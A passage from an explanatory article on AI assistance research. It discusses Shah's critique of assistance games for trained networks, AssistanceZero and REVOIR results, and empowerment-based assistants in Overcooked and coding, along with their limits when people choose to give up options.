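| Asghari and colleagues | Networks with random starting values | Disagreement among 100 networks | Nothing to learn |
| Qi and colleagues | Any suitable prior over rewards | Exact updating, in theory | Unknown, with its own prior |

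### What a trained network has learned

Rohin Shah, who defended assistance games in the debate with Armstrong, thinks they describe well what people want from an AI, but he doesn't expect them to solve the problem for systems produced by large-scale deep learning. Training searches for a network that scores well, and that network then does the reasoning. To provide the safety of an assistance game, the network itself would have to be uncertain about people's wishes and learn about them from what people do. But training only constrains the network's behavior on the training examples. Many networks could behave identically on those examples, and only some of them would reason this way. Shah would be more optimistic if advanced AI worked by explicit planning or search.

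One of the AssistanceZero experiments illustrates his point. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the tree search after training, the assistant did just as well, finishing 80.2 per cent of the house compared with 79.8 per cent with the search on. Without the search, it chose its moves directly and didn't consult its predictions about the house. It still behaved as if it were unsure of the house's design, at least on the test houses, but nobody had specified the calculation that produced this behavior.

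REVOIR avoids part of the problem by keeping its hypotheses in plain text, where developers can read them, and using ordinary code to compare asking with acting. A trained network still proposes and scores the hypotheses, so the objection applies to that step. The models in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' tests lacked this structure and did not reason as the theory recommends. GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification when its reasoning effort was set above low. It seems to have used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check its interpretation of the question.

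Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in an assistance game as well. One model would play a user with a task hidden from the assistant, and a second model that knows the task would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would do better by asking when it is unsure, and would gain little by fooling the user. This looks like an improvement on rewarding single responses, but by Shah's argument it would still select for the right behavior without determining how the network produces it.

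Shah also doubted that researchers had good ways to keep explicit probabilities over complicated reward functions. The Minecraft assistant weakens that concern for goals that divide neatly into cells, but few human wishes divide that way.

### Helping without inferring rewards

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) takes a rival approach. It trains an assistant to increase the influence a person's actions have on the future, which researchers call *empowerment*, without using a posterior over preferences. Empowerment is measured by how much information the person's present action gives about a later state. Suppose someone stands between two rooms and both doors are blocked. They stay where they are whatever they try, so their action gives no information. If the assistant clears both doors and the person is equally likely to go through either, the action gives ln 2,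 or about 0.69, nats of information. The assistant can clear the doors without guessing which room the person wants.

The paper proves that, when the assistant looks far enough ahead,

√(total empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

where e is about 2.718 and β measures how reliably the person pursues their goals. A high level of empowerment therefore guarantees a high average reward. But the average is over a flat distribution of possible reward functions, so a prior over preferences comes back in the guarantee, and the theorem promises nothing to a person with particular wishes.

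In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, an assistant using empowerment helped a simulated partner more than one that inferred rewards. In a cramped kitchen, empowerment scored 91, reward inference scored 39, and random actions scored 69. In the two other kitchens, empowerment did best, and reward inference did about as well as random actions. A method that can't beat random actions is a poor representative of reward inference, and AssistanceZero shows that other versions can work. Still, these results show that an assistant can be useful without a model of what its partner wants.

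*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants, which often begin with helpful suggestions but then write the wrong functions. In a user study, programmers preferred the empowering assistant to a baseline. The empowering assistant had learned without feedback from people or knowledge of their intentions.

The main difficulty is that people often want to give up options. The 2024 paper mentions a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on vacation, which is no reason for an assistant to obstruct the decision to have one. The shop's owner might likewise want to sign an exclusive contract with a courier she trusts. An assistant that maximizes her influence over future deliveries would count the contract as a loss. To find out that she doesn't mind, it would have to learn something about her preferences.
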